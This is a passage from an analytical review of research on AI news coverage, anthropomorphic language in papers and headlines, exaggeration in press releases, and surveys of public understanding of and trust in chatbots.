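North American stories more often had morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias, while stories from the other regions more often had morals about development, progress and cooperation. AI came across negatively in 33% of the North American stories (the rest were neutral or positive) and in 13% to 15% of those elsewhere. Piper and Pearman cite a 2025 comparison of 12 countries by Muhammad Ittefaq and colleagues that also found North American coverage relatively negative.

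"Cautionary" is a broad category in this study. Its 13 keywords include "trust", "safety" and "security", so a story praising software that makes banking more secure could count as cautionary.

Piper and Pearman attribute most of the regional difference to the general negativity of North American news. In the comparison articles, 41% of North American items were negative, against 15% to 25% elsewhere. When they compared AI stories of similar tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0.

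The explanation is plausible, because many people find American news gloomy, but this evidence for it is weak. The comparison articles had matched the search for "AI" but were judged not to be about it, so they were not a sample of ordinary news. The instructions in the paper's appendix were also for judging how a story represents AI, not how negative the story is. If the models received the same instructions for the comparison articles, the 41% does not measure gloom about crime or elections. A story that presents AI badly will usually have a cautionary moral, so adjusting for tone also removes much of what the researchers wanted to explain.

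Coverage in the other regions may be unusually uncritical. The Chinese state owns China Daily, and Qatar's government funds Al Jazeera. Both governments promote AI in their development plans, so the low level of criticism in these outlets does not necessarily mean that North American papers exaggerate.

A separate study by Bárbara Mota found a comparable divide between richer and poorer countries. The Freie Universität Berlin's *Neue Publikation* (2026) describes her analysis of 6,829 articles published between 2010 and 2024 in 12 newspapers, half from the Global North and half from the Global South. Countries that have adopted AI more slowly place greater hopes in it, partly as a way to depend less on foreign technology. Coverage of AI and politics grew more than sixfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release, and much of it described a race between China and the United States. *Informing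 AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, which compares six countries, also finds a political divide within the United States, where left- and right-leaning outlets emphasise different risks.

### Promotional or alarmed?

Nielsen finds that research suggests coverage of AI is generally positive and led by industry. He cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues that found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Many people in technology nevertheless feel that the press is against them, and Nielsen describes private complaints about relentlessly negative stories and "killer robots". The newer studies of danger and caution seem to contradict the review because they measured different things.

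| Study | News examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues | Six UK outlets, published 2018 | Subjects of articles and types of source | Industry led the coverage |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US papers, 2021–22 | Benefits, costs and grand promises | Slightly more benefits than costs; few grand promises |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 free news sites, 2022–23 | Language about danger in sentences on AI | More danger after ChatGPT |
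| Piper and Pearman | 12 English-language outlets, 2022–24 | Morals of stories and portrayal of AI | North America the most cautionary |
| Carma, via Middle East AI News | 500 outlets, 2025 | Positive or negative presentation | 57% positive |

One article can support several of these results. For example, a report on the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra might quote the company's president, describe the model's mathematical result and mention that OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability as critical. The report would be promotional in origin, but some of its content would be alarming. Brennen's team would count an industry announcement and an industry source, while Ryazanov's method would detect the danger. Vicsek's coders might decide that benefits dominated, and a language model might summarize the moral as "responsibility".

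The trends are also compatible, because language about danger can start from a low level and become more common while most articles remain favourable.

A scale from positive to negative also leaves out much of what people argue about. Anthis and colleagues identify three debates about AI. The debate over method is about whether engineers should build AI from explicit rules or let abilities emerge from large-scale training. The debate over mind is about whether AI is a tool or something closer to a person. The debate over morality is about whether development should slow down or speed up, and it fits most easily on a positive-to-negative scale. An enthusiast and a pessimist can both describe a chatbot as having a mind of its own, and both are exaggerating if the evidence doesn't support that description.

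Tone scores also don't measure whether coverage presents AI as inevitable. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports on João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. They found less hype than critics had claimed, but all three newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable, while leaving open what it would be, and often compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães argues that such coverage served the interests of large technology companies even when it was critical, because it gave little room to people who want to stop the technology from spreading. Leach made a similar complaint about the Senate hearings.

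### Tone and accuracy

None of these studies checked whether the articles were accurate, so the share of positive articles does not measure how much of the coverage is hype, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence. An article may be favourable because it correctly describes a real result, or critical because it relies on a model that is three years out of date.

*Disappointment or hype?* comes closest, but it defines hype by language and volume. It counts a period as hype if coverage is growing and articles make extremely positive predictions or use words such as "revolutionary". By that rule, an article calling Astra's work on prime numbers a breakthrough would contain hype rhetoric even if mathematicians agreed, while an article that calmly reported a false accuracy rate would not.

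The definition also excludes underclaiming. More than half of the articles from 2021 and 2022 mentioned AI's shortcomings, and some predicted small, gradual changes. ChatGPT appeared five months after the period ended, and those forecasts look wrong in hindsight, but that alone doesn't make them underclaiming. A fair test would be what a reporter could have known in early 2022, when GPT-3 had been out for almost two years and had already shown that one model could attempt many tasks from written instructions.

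Such a check would take much more work than coding tone. Researchers would have to list each statement about what a system could do, find the results available on the day of publication, and ask specialists to compare the two. The specialists would need to know which version of the system the article was about, and many news articles leave that out.

### Why coverage follows the companies

Product launches are convenient for newsrooms because they happen on a known date and the company provides a demonstration and someone to quote. When a big company releases a model, readers who open three news sites will probably find similar stories, according to SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*. At least two outlets began their headlines on the Astra launch with a quote from OpenAI's president, "Welcome to the AGI era". Neither headline was false, since both put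 the words in quotation marks and named OpenAI, but the slogan took up space that could have been used to describe what the model had done.

The pressure to publish quickly makes this worse. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that much of the coverage repeated companies' agendas, such as by announcing their new products, especially in specialist technology outlets. It cites an earlier analysis of five Brazilian technology sites, each of which published an average of 50 articles a day. Reporters working at that pace tend to use material from public-relations agencies because it is easy to digest, and so they repeat its claims. This explanation fits the published articles well, but it can't be confirmed from the articles alone.

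*The Case for Journalism on AI* estimates that only about 20 journalists worldwide cover AI full-time, and roughly 100 part-time. The figures come from Shakeel Hashim of Tarbell, an organisation that supports AI journalism and so has a reason to emphasise the shortage. But even if the true numbers are five times higher, most of the 842 articles a month that Ryazanov's team found on 18 sites must have come from people who also cover other subjects. J. Scott Brennen, the UK study's lead author, also pointed to cuts in science and technology reporting, according to the Reuters Institute.

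Reporters who know the subject may still call the same few people. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study of 30 years of US and UK news in which ten AI scholars accounted for 70% of the media space. The study also found a preference for industry experts over academics. In interviews about Canadian coverage, one journalist defended going to developers by asking who could be better placed to talk about AI than the people making it. The same argument is used for having executives testify to the Senate. Its weakness in both cases is that developers also gain most from a favourable account.

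### Reporting that corrected company claims

Journalists have criticised the coverage too. In *'Journalists are feeding the AI hype machine'*, Melissa Heikkilä, then a senior reporter at MIT Technology Review, told the BBC that there was "more hype and obfuscation" about what the technology can do, and that reporters could add to it by describing AI as if it were human. She also called AI "the best beat" because it is a story about power.

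Some reporters corrected the companies' claims. In 2021 the New York Times revisited Watson, which IBM had once promoted with sweeping promises, and called it an example of "technological hype and hubris". In 2022 Karen Hao and Miles Kruppa reported in the Wall Street Journal on the gap between AI spending and results, and researchers in their article warned that some businesses were exaggerating what their systems could do. Vicsek and colleagues cite both articles and note that the Journal, despite its favourable coverage, did not promote hype more than the other two newspapers.

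Reporters can also challenge a claim when they have no independent source to quote. Among New York Times articles that cited only people with a stake in the product, 38% still emphasised drawbacks, because the journalists added their own criticism. The figure was 7% at the Wall Street Journal. A direct question can help too, as it did when a reporter at the Astra briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI.

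Coverage can also be too sceptical. *The Case for Journalism on AI* criticises many outlets for treating all discussion of AGI as marketing and not taking the possibility of rapid progress seriously. The companies' shifting definitions give reporters good reason to distrust the term "AGI", but not to ignore test results, which they can describe without using the term.

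## How research papers and headlines describe language models

Reporters who describe AI as if it were human may be copying researchers. Computer scientists write that a model "understands" a question or "struggles" with a task, and a journalist who repeats the verb is reporting the paper accurately. Several teams have measured this anthropomorphism in papers and news stories to see where it is most common and whether it is growing.

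### How AnthroScore works

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *ANTHROSCORE*, introduced a program that scores how human a sentence makes a system sound. The program replaces the name of the system with a blank, and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, gives a probability for each word that could fill it. The program adds up the probabilities of "he", "she", "him" and "her", does the same for "it" and "its", and takes the natural logarithm of the ratio:

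A = ln(P(human pronouns) ÷ P(non-human pronouns))

For example, "The language model is used to translate letters" becomes "____ is used to translate letters". Suppose RoBERTa gives human pronouns a total probability of 0.02 and non-human ones 0.40. (The remaining 0.58 goes to words the score ignores, such as "this".) The ratio is 0.05, so "it" is 20 times as likely as "he" or "she". The score is the logarithm of that ratio, about −3.0. If "____ understands how to translate letters" gets 0.30 for human pronouns and 0.10 for non-human ones, the ratio is 3 and the score is 1.1. A score of 0 means that both kinds of pronoun are equally likely. A longer text's score is the average over its sentences, about −0.95 for these two.

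To check the program against human judgement, two of the researchers marked whether each of 400 sentences implied that the system could feel, act on its surroundings or think. They did this without seeing the program's scores. On the 300 sentences chosen at random, their first labels had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.40 (kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement). They discussed their disagreements, labelled the sentences again and reached 0.87.

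Sentences that they considered human-like were more likely to have above-average scores, and the link was far too strong to be chance. But it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.24 in the random sample. The average score in that sample was −3.28, so a sentence could score above average even if RoBERTa assigned "it" ten times the probability of "he" or "she". The score is therefore better for comparing thousands of sentences than for judging one.

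### Abstracts and headlines

Cheng and colleagues scored three collections. The largest contained the abstracts of 601,964 computer-science and statistics papers posted to the online archive arXiv from 2007 to 2023. Another held 55,185 abstracts from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences publish much of the research on language models. The third held the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news stories that together cited 8,436 of the arXiv papers. In each collection, the program searched for eight words for technical systems, including "model", "algorithm" and "software".

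Most research writing treats these systems as things, with an average score of −3.28. Papers that mentioned language models scored higher than other papers. In those papers, terms such as "GPT-3" scored higher than general words such as "algorithm", but still well below words for people. The search terms for these papers included "BERT", so "language model" here covers systems that some researchers would not call large.

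Scores rose over the years in both collections of abstracts. Among the ten most popular fields on arXiv, however, only machine learning had a significant rise, so much of the overall increase may have come from the growing number of machine-learning papers rather than a change in how everyone writes. Scores for headlines did not rise significantly. Ryazanov and colleagues likewise found no increase after ChatGPT's launch in news sentences that presented "AI" as thinking or speaking.

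Headlines scored higher than abstracts overall and in each of the ten fields. Cheng and colleagues call the level "much higher" but show the gap in a chart without stating its size. The news sample is also much smaller, with about 3,000 mentions of the eight words, compared with about 950,000 in the arXiv abstracts.

Some of the gap probably comes from how abstracts and headlines are written. In abstracts, researchers often say they "propose" or "evaluate" a model, so they are the actors and the model is what they work on. A headline writer has room for one actor, and in "AI beats champion" that actor is the machine. The gap remained when the team compared headlines with only the abstracts they cited, so it doesn't exist only because journalists pick papers with more human-like language. But the comparison can't separate a journalist's exaggeration from the ordinary grammar of headlines.

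Human readers found a smaller difference. Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, had three students label the claims in 601 abstracts from a 2022 ACL conference and in 49 full news articles, and an academic reviewed every label. The students separated explicit cases, such as "the model understands", from ambiguous ones, such as "the model learnt", which an expert would read as a technical term.

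| Wording of the claim | Abstracts (3,584 claims) | News (756 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly human-like | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| Ambiguous | 19.8% | 17.2% |
| Not human-like | 77.3% | 75.5% |

The news articles were two and a half times as likely as the abstracts to use explicitly human-like wording, but the overall shares were nearly the same, at 24.5% and 22.7%. The gap in explicit wording is uncertain because it is based on 55 sentences from the news. The articles date from May and June 2023 and the abstracts from before ChatGPT, so some of the difference could reflect the change in subject.

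The study's summary gives a more dramatic comparison, with some human-like wording in 88% of news articles and 74% of abstracts, but its table supports 64% for the abstracts. Either way, an article had far more chances to include such wording, because articles averaged about 15 labelled claims and abstracts about six.

### What a high score means

The examples that Cheng and colleagues print show why a sentence can score high without being misleading. One high-scoring sentence describes a program that assigns computing jobs to servers, in which "the system must decide" whether to admit or reject a job. Here "decide" means applying a rule, and few readers of a paper on servers would imagine the program weighing its options. The sentence also uses "it" for the job, which may have raised the score by making "it" a confusing word for the system.

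Another begins "Large language models don't actually think". In slides for a talk on the work, Cheng and colleagues give its score as 1.9, meaning a human pronoun is almost seven times as likely as "it", although the writer was warning people not to treat models as human. RoBERTa only predicts a suitable pronoun, and the subject of "think" is usually a person, even when the verb is negated. The score isn't entirely wrong, however, since the sentence goes on to say that models "make things up", which does sound like something a person does.

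A third high-scoring sentence reports that an AI system was able to defeat human players, which can be a plain statement of a result. A sentence about AI models with "the capability to mimic" human cognition scores low, although it makes a much larger claim about what the models can do. The models are the object of that sentence, something DeepMind makes, so "it" fits more easily.

In *AnthroSet*, Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer (2025) tested AnthroScore on 600 sentences they had selected and labelled by hand. They counted only scores above 1 as human-like. The program produced no false alarms in the groups where they could check for them, but it missed most of the human-like sentences. It caught 11% of those that gave AI a human role, such as "the AI coach", and 2% of those with phrases such as "ChatGPT's cognitive abilities". The program hides the whole phrase that contains the system's name,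 so in "conscious AI systems" it also hides "conscious" before RoBERTa processes the sentence.

Lonke and colleagues count deciding as a human ability, so under their rules the program could be correct to flag the sentence about servers. They tested whether the program finds human-like language, not whether that language would mislead anyone, so the lack of false alarms doesn't settle the objection about "decide".

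Shardlow and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.19 between AnthroScore and their own labels. This was a harsh test because they had AnthroScore search only for terms such as "language model" and "GPT", so it would have skipped an abstract that said "our model" throughout. A program they trained on their labels reached 0.52, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Experts disagree too. When Lonke and colleagues had a second linguist label some of the sentences, agreement (kappa) was 0.92 for the clear cases in one batch but fell to 0.39 when borderline cases were included. Even plain words that are hard to avoid when describing what any machine does can affect the result. Shardlow et al. (2025) report in *Learn, Achieve, Predict, Propose, Forget, Suffer* that "can" tends to appear in descriptions that people label as human-like.

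### Papers since ChatGPT

*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) extended the measurements to the end of 2024. Instead of the average score, it reported the share of abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above 0. Across 158,847 computer-science abstracts that mentioned a system, network or model, this share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among those that mentioned LLMs, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

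Like Ryazanov and colleagues' count of articles with danger labels, this measure rises when writers mention their subject more often. Suppose each mention has a 12% chance of scoring above 0, independently of the others. An abstract with four mentions has a 40% chance of being counted (1 − 0.88⁴), and one with five has a 47% chance. One extra mention per abstract could therefore produce nearly the whole increase without any change in style.

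The level is also uncertain. Ibrahim and Cheng applied the same measure to older ACL abstracts and found that the share rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Computer scientists in general probably did not use human-like language three times as often in January 2023 as language researchers had in 2022, especially since the original study found more of it in language research than in other fields. The gap more likely comes from differences in how the two collections were searched or processed, so the trend within each collection is more informative than a comparison between them.

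Shardlow and colleagues provide some independent support for a long-term rise. They ran their trained program on 44,870 ACL abstracts from before 2024 and found an upward trend at every conference they examined. They point out that the conferences have also moved from linguistics towards machine learning, where words such as "learning" and "attention" are standard terms.

In Ibrahim and Cheng's study, dialogue systems, ethics, and research on how models work internally had the highest shares. Ethics researchers often warn against treating AI as human, but they also write about whether models deceive or discriminate, which is hard to do with neutral verbs. Grammar and word meaning, the field's older subjects, had the lowest shares.

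None of these researchers wants to ban such language. Cheng and colleagues write that this language gives readers an intuition for unfamiliar technology and helps people with less technical knowledge. They also describe a "double bind" in which people get better results by addressing a model as if it were a person, because an instruction such as "Think step-by-step" can improve its answers. They advise choosing verbs carefully and writing, for example, that a model's performance is poor instead of that it "struggles".

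Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned about how the habit affects research. They credit human comparisons with inspiring useful methods, including instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting, but think the field relies on them too much. A researcher who pictures reasoning as talking to oneself will have a model write out its steps in English, but could instead feed the network's internal numbers straight back into it without turning them into words. Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to pursue both approaches. Their case for variety is reasonable, though it doesn't depend on the exact share of abstracts that contain a human-like verb.

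### Claims that models can reason

*Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024) surveyed both what papers claimed and how they tested it. This gives better evidence than counting verbs, which can't show whether papers claim more than their experiments support. De Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, collected 3,914 texts that cited OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 or GPT-4, starting with the most cited. After he removed books, opinion pieces and papers on other subjects, 2,054 research papers remained. He used "LLM" loosely for models that generate text and have at least a billion parameters, a definition that excludes BERT.

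GPT-4o labelled the papers. De Wynter checked samples of about 100 papers for most labels and found that the labels were right 92% of the time on average. Accuracy was 96% for claims that models can reason, but only 74% for whether researchers had released their data. GPT-4o also repeatedly inserted text about downloading the film *The Nun II*.

Of the papers, 57% claimed a state-of-the-art result, meaning the best so far on some test. Only about a quarter of those included a statistical test, which would help show whether a small improvement was more than luck. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of papers claiming that models can reason rose by 15%, while claims that they cannot reason became less common. The 15% figure needs some caution because an appendix lists claims of reasoning among the things that declined. The appendix may be a mistake, since the main text and the abstract both describe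 a rise.

Papers that said models can reason often used only another language model to grade the answers, while papers that said models cannot reason more often used only people. If the two kinds of grader have different standards, researchers could reach opposite conclusions from similar answers. De Wynter recommends using more than one kind of grader and defining "reasoning" before testing it, since the word can refer to formal logic, analogy or finding the best explanation.

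More claims of reasoning do not by themselves mean more hype. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was considerably better than earlier models at many problems, so researchers had new results to report. Researchers who still wrote in 2024 that models could not reason might have been understating what the models could do. De Wynter recorded whether claims and tests were present, but not whether the claims were correct or the tests were good. His survey ended in June 2024, so it provides little evidence about the models now sold under the "reasoning" label.

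Research culture seems able to change quickly. In 2022, major language-research conferences began requiring papers to include a limitations section, and the share of papers with one rose by 40% between 2021 and 2022. The share then held steady, while ethics sections and statistical tests became less common.

### What happens in press releases

Comparing abstracts with headlines leaves out the press release, which many reporters read before either. Health researchers have studied its influence closely. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles they described and 668 news stories.

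The researchers counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article. For instance, if an article reported that wine drinkers had higher cancer rates, a release saying that wine "increases cancer risk" would be exaggerated, because the study had not shown that wine was the cause. They also looked for advice to readers that was stronger than the article's, and for findings in animals or cells presented as findings about people.

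| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News with it, if the release had it | News with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying results to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the universities' press releases. The study doesn't prove that the releases caused it. Some findings are easy to overstate, so a press officer and a reporter could make the same mistake independently. But the difference between 81% and 18% is hard to explain unless some reporters copied from the releases.

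Exaggeration seemed to bring universities little benefit. Releases with exaggerated advice led to at least one news story 59% of the time, compared with 52% for releases without it. The gap was also about seven percentage points for the other two types of exaggeration. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the samples were small enough that the true advantage could have been 20 points or more. Press offices may have responded to the criticism. In a later study, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report that one of the three problems, overstated causal claims, became less common.

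Applying these percentages to AI would be a mistake, because Sumner and colleagues studied universities, while much of the most prominent AI news starts with companies that have products to sell. Their method also treats the journal article as the baseline, so it cannot detect exaggeration that begins in the article. That is a bigger problem for AI, where the "article" may be a company's own report. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had not gone through peer review when de Wynter collected his papers, more than a year after its release. A news story that repeated the report's claims exactly would count as accurate under this method, even if the report had overstated what the model could do.

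## What surveys show the public understands

Readers may have their own ideas of how chatbots work, whatever verbs researchers and journalists choose, and surveys can measure some of those ideas. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, and the pollster Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults multiple-choice questions about chatbots. Their analysis focused on attitudes, but they released the full data, which the education researcher Mishra (2026) used in *How do people think AI works?* to count how many respondents knew what the software does.

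### What people think a chatbot does

Most people knew what chatbots are for, but far fewer knew how they work. Mishra found that 86% chose writing and answering questions with text as the purpose of chatbots, over playing video games, controlling robots or managing spreadsheets.

| Question | Answer Mishra counts as right | Most popular other answer | Remaining answers he reports |
|---|---|---|---|
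| What is AI doing when it responds to a prompt? | Guessing the next words from patterns it learned: 28% | Looking up the exact answer in a database: 45% | Following prewritten responses: 21%; a human writes each answer: 6% |
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote rules for it: 33% | People typed in answers to millions of questions: 23% |
| What is a "hallucination"? | The AI makes something up: 51% | The AI creates images in its mind: 21% | Too many questions overwhelm the AI: 18% |

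Regular users did no better on the first question, with 27% choosing the next-word answer and 44% the database. Frequent users and college graduates did better on the question about how AI learns, while older people tended to choose the programmers' rules. On the hallucination question, 52% of non-users answered correctly, compared with 49% of users. That gap could easily be chance, since the survey's margin of error was 3.2 percentage points for the whole sample and is larger for each group.

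The four answers to the first question add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not choose "don't know", and some must have guessed. If they guessed at random, each answer would have received the same number of guesses. Only 6% chose the hidden human, so at most 24% (4 × 6%) could have been guessing. That would leave at least 39% who believed the database answer and at least 22% who knew that chatbots predict words. More people could have guessed, though, because someone with no idea how chatbots work can still rule out a human typing every reply.

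### Is "looks it up" wrong?

Mishra worries that people who think chatbots take their answers from a database will trust them too much, because they will assume the answers are verified facts. He is right that the trained network has no list of answers. But respondents know chatbots as products, and many chatbots search the web before they reply. Someone who has watched a chatbot search for last night's football scores has good reason to say that it looks things up.

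The database answer is still false because of the word "exact". Even after a search, the network composes its reply one token at a time and can misreport the page it was given. But the results can't show how many of the 45% paid attention to "exact" and how many chose the answer closest to "it searches".

Lin traces such errors to confusion about where a chatbot's information is. Some is in the network's parameters, which hold a compressed and imperfect record of the training text. Some is in the context, the text the network processes for a particular reply, which includes the conversation so far and any search results. Other information is outside the network, in web pages, user profiles and company documents, and the surrounding software can copy passages from these into the context. People who have watched a chatbot search may assume that everything it writes comes from a document, while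 those who have learned that it "just predicts words" may assume that it can't check anything. Lin cites a test of up-to-date knowledge in which adding search results to the prompt improved GPT-4's factual accuracy by 33% to 49% without changing the network.

The same confusion affects beliefs about privacy. People can be wrong about the same chatbot whether they believe it remembers them or forgets everything. Its parameters stay fixed while people talk to it, so in that sense it doesn't learn from a conversation. But the company may store the conversation, put parts of it into later prompts or use it to train another model.

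Mishra's other questions have similar problems. The 23% who chose typed-in answers picked something close to instruction tuning, which is a real stage of training, though a later and much smaller one. Mishra calls reading huge amounts of text only the "most accurate" option.

The hallucination question partly tests vocabulary. Mishra concludes that about half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, but someone can know this without knowing the technical word. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), suggests that many people do. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, 45% gave distrust of their accuracy as a major reason for not using them, and another 30% gave it as a minor one. That is 75% of non-users, compared with the 52% who recognised the word in the Searchlight data. The surveys took place six months apart and define non-users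 differently, but the gap is large.

Questions about how chatbots behave would have clearer answers. A survey could ask whether a chatbot always gives the same reply to the same question, or whether it can cite a page that doesn't support its claim. Respondents could answer correctly without knowing whether the researcher meant the network or the product.

### Watching people use Copilot

Interviews can show what people mean by "looks it up". In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Participants thought aloud as they looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out in a city. They then explained why they thought Copilot had given those answers.

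Participants most often pictured a search engine that summarises its results. The researchers call this "surprisingly close" to how Copilot works, because Copilot bases its replies on a Bing search. In the Searchlight survey, a participant with this view might well have chosen the database, and Mishra would have counted the answer as wrong.

Participants had a fairly accurate picture of the product, but that didn't make them careful. They knew that chatbots can make things up, yet they treated citations as a sign that an answer was sound and often didn't open them. One participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and took one of the cited pages for health-service information about thyme. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, the participant found that it offered training in how to talk to people in distress and that "thyme" was part of a mnemonic. The participant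 still thought the answer was correct because it seemed logical.

This complicates Mishra's worry about trust. People could become careless if they believe that a chatbot retrieves verified facts, but also if they correctly believe that it searches the web and lists its sources. When participants checked an answer, they often used a search engine, which is where they thought Copilot had found it.

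They were more clearly mistaken about repeated questions. Many expected Copilot to give the same reply to the same question later if its sources hadn't changed. But each reply is a random sample, so it can change even when the sources don't.

The study is small. Its participants were recruited from King's College London, their average age was 25, and 17 were women. They used a version of Copilot that ran on GPT-4. The study can show that a belief exists and how someone reasons from it, but not how common the belief is.

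### What "AI" and "LLM" mean to the public

On 7 April 2026, YouGov (2026) told 1,000 Americans that tools like ChatGPT and Claude are built on LLMs, and asked what the letters stand for. Only 34% knew, and 48% weren't sure. The share who knew was 60% among Generation Z but 18% among baby boomers, and even among people who use AI every day it was 41%.

This is the most direct evidence on whether the public knows the term, but the question used the abbreviation. Some people who didn't recognise the initials might have recognised "large language model" written out. Others may have known what the initials stood for without knowing that such a model predicts tokens. YouGov's 34% and Mishra's 28% are close, but they come from different samples, so nobody can tell from them whether the people who know the name also know how the software works.

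Pew asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots led with 29%, followed by robots and science fiction with 8%. Only 6% mentioned generative AI or LLMs, which Pew coded as one category, and 3% named search engines. The term that dominates research on these systems is therefore not the first that most Americans think of. But a first association isn't a definition, and a computer scientist might also say "ChatGPT".

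The public uses "AI" to mean more than chatbots, however. In the same survey, 51% said they interacted with AI at least once a day, but only 24% used a chatbot that often, so at least 27% of adults must have been counting other things as AI too. These probably included smart speakers and the AI summaries above search results, which 60% said they read. But some of Seymour's participants thought of Copilot as AI and of TikTok's recommendations as the work of an "algorithm", although such recommendation software also learns from data.

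Small changes in wording can greatly change survey results. Two months after Pew found that 51% of Americans interact with AI daily, YouGov found that only 18% use AI tools daily. YouGov's question listed recommendation systems and voice assistants as examples, which should have raised the figure. "Use" may suggest a deliberate choice, while people can "interact" with AI that appears without their asking. The samples and answer options also differed. A heading in YouGov's article puts daily use at more than four in five Americans, but that is roughly the share who have ever used AI.

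Respondents also learn what the terms mean from the surveys themselves. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, asked Americans whether they ever use "large language models (also known as LLMs or generative AI)", and counted 52% as users. But generative AI includes image generators that output no text, and Rogers and Luccioni's definition of an LLM excludes these. Pew, which asked about "an AI chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", got 49% almost a year later. Pew's own figure had risen from 33% in August 2024, although comparing its 49% with the centre's 52% would suggest that use had fallen slightly. The rise may understate the growth in current use, because Pew's 2024 question counted anyone who had ever tried a chatbot.

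Pew stopped explaining AI in its surveys in 2026. Earlier surveys described it to respondents as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. The share who had heard a lot about AI was 47% with the explanation in June 2025 and 48% without it in February 2026. People evidently feel they know the term without help, but the question doesn't show whether they all understand it the same way.

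### Use and trust in the UK

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults. Despite the title, the survey questions used the phrase "AI chatbots". Enock and Margetts first told respondents that these are "technically called large language models, or LLMs" and can generate text, speech or images. They gave examples such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Replika, and excluded voice assistants like Alexa and Siri.

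That description was sensible for a public survey, though researchers who separate the network from the chatbot would reject it. If most British people are as unfamiliar with the abbreviation as Americans are, a question about "LLMs" would have confused them. The results therefore describe trust in finished products, including any search tools and citations, and are weak evidence of trust in language models themselves.

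Most respondents trusted the information at least somewhat on five of the six topics:

| Topic | At least somewhat | Very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 71% | 24% |
| Climate change | 70% | 24% |
| Legal matters | 69% | 19% |
| Health | 67% | 18% |
| Elections | 63% | 16% |
| Personal relationships | 38% | 10% |

Respondents trusted chatbots more than newspapers, television and social media on every topic, but less than experts and online search. The comparison with search is imprecise because some chatbots search the web and some search engines put an AI-written summary above their results. A person who rated Google highly may have been thinking partly of text that a language model wrote.

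These figures don't show whether people trust chatbots too much, because Enock and Margetts did not measure how often the chatbots are right. Trusting a mostly reliable source "somewhat" is reasonable. The much lower figure for relationships suggests that people's trust depends on the subject.

Regular users trusted chatbots more. Enock and Margetts describe them as between 3.27 and 4.54 times more likely to trust a chatbot, depending on the topic, but those numbers are odds ratios, which exaggerate the difference when read as likelihoods. For health, the odds ratio was 3.64. If 45% of other people trusted chatbots on health, their odds would be 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or 0.82. Multiplying that by 3.64 gives odds of 2.98 for regular users, which corresponds to 75%. Regular users would then be about 1.7 times as likely to trust a chatbot, which is still a big gap. Using chatbots may build trust, people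 who distrust them may stay away, or both.

The sample also had an unusually high share of chatbot users. Nearly 93% had used a chatbot at least once, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. They recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid studies, and 89% of their respondents rated their own digital skills as good or very good. Since regular users trust chatbots more, trust across the whole country is probably lower than the survey found.

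Among people who used chatbots at least weekly, 45% found the interactions slightly human-like, 36% moderately and 5% completely, while 12% chose "not at all". The answers describe how the conversations felt and don't imply that 86% of these users believe chatbots have minds.

### What legislators and their staff know

There is little evidence about what policymakers know. National surveys don't provide it, because a random sample of even 5,000 American adults will almost never include a member of Congress, and pollsters don't report results for congressional staff. Lin writes that policymakers, like researchers and ordinary users, can hold informal theories of AI alongside technical knowledge, but doesn't measure how many do.

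The Senate hearings provide only anecdotal evidence of how well legislators understand AI. Senator John Kennedy asked witnesses to assume that many members of Congress didn't understand AI, and Josh Hawley applied findings from a study of BERT to ChatGPT. Kennedy may have been guessing about his colleagues, and Hawley may have been reading from an aide's note. A senator can also ask a simple question for the public's benefit while knowing the answer. Privately asking legislators and their staff the same questions that pollsters ask the public would therefore be a better test than counting mistakes in transcripts.

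Lin examines written rules, which show how institutions describe the technology but not what individuals believe. The academic publisher SAGE warns authors that some LLMs may have been trained only on data up to a certain year, which could leave their knowledge incomplete. This is true of a network, but a chatbot with web search can find newer material. If SAGE is making an error, it is attributing the network's limits to the whole product, which is the reverse of the error in the Searchlight survey.

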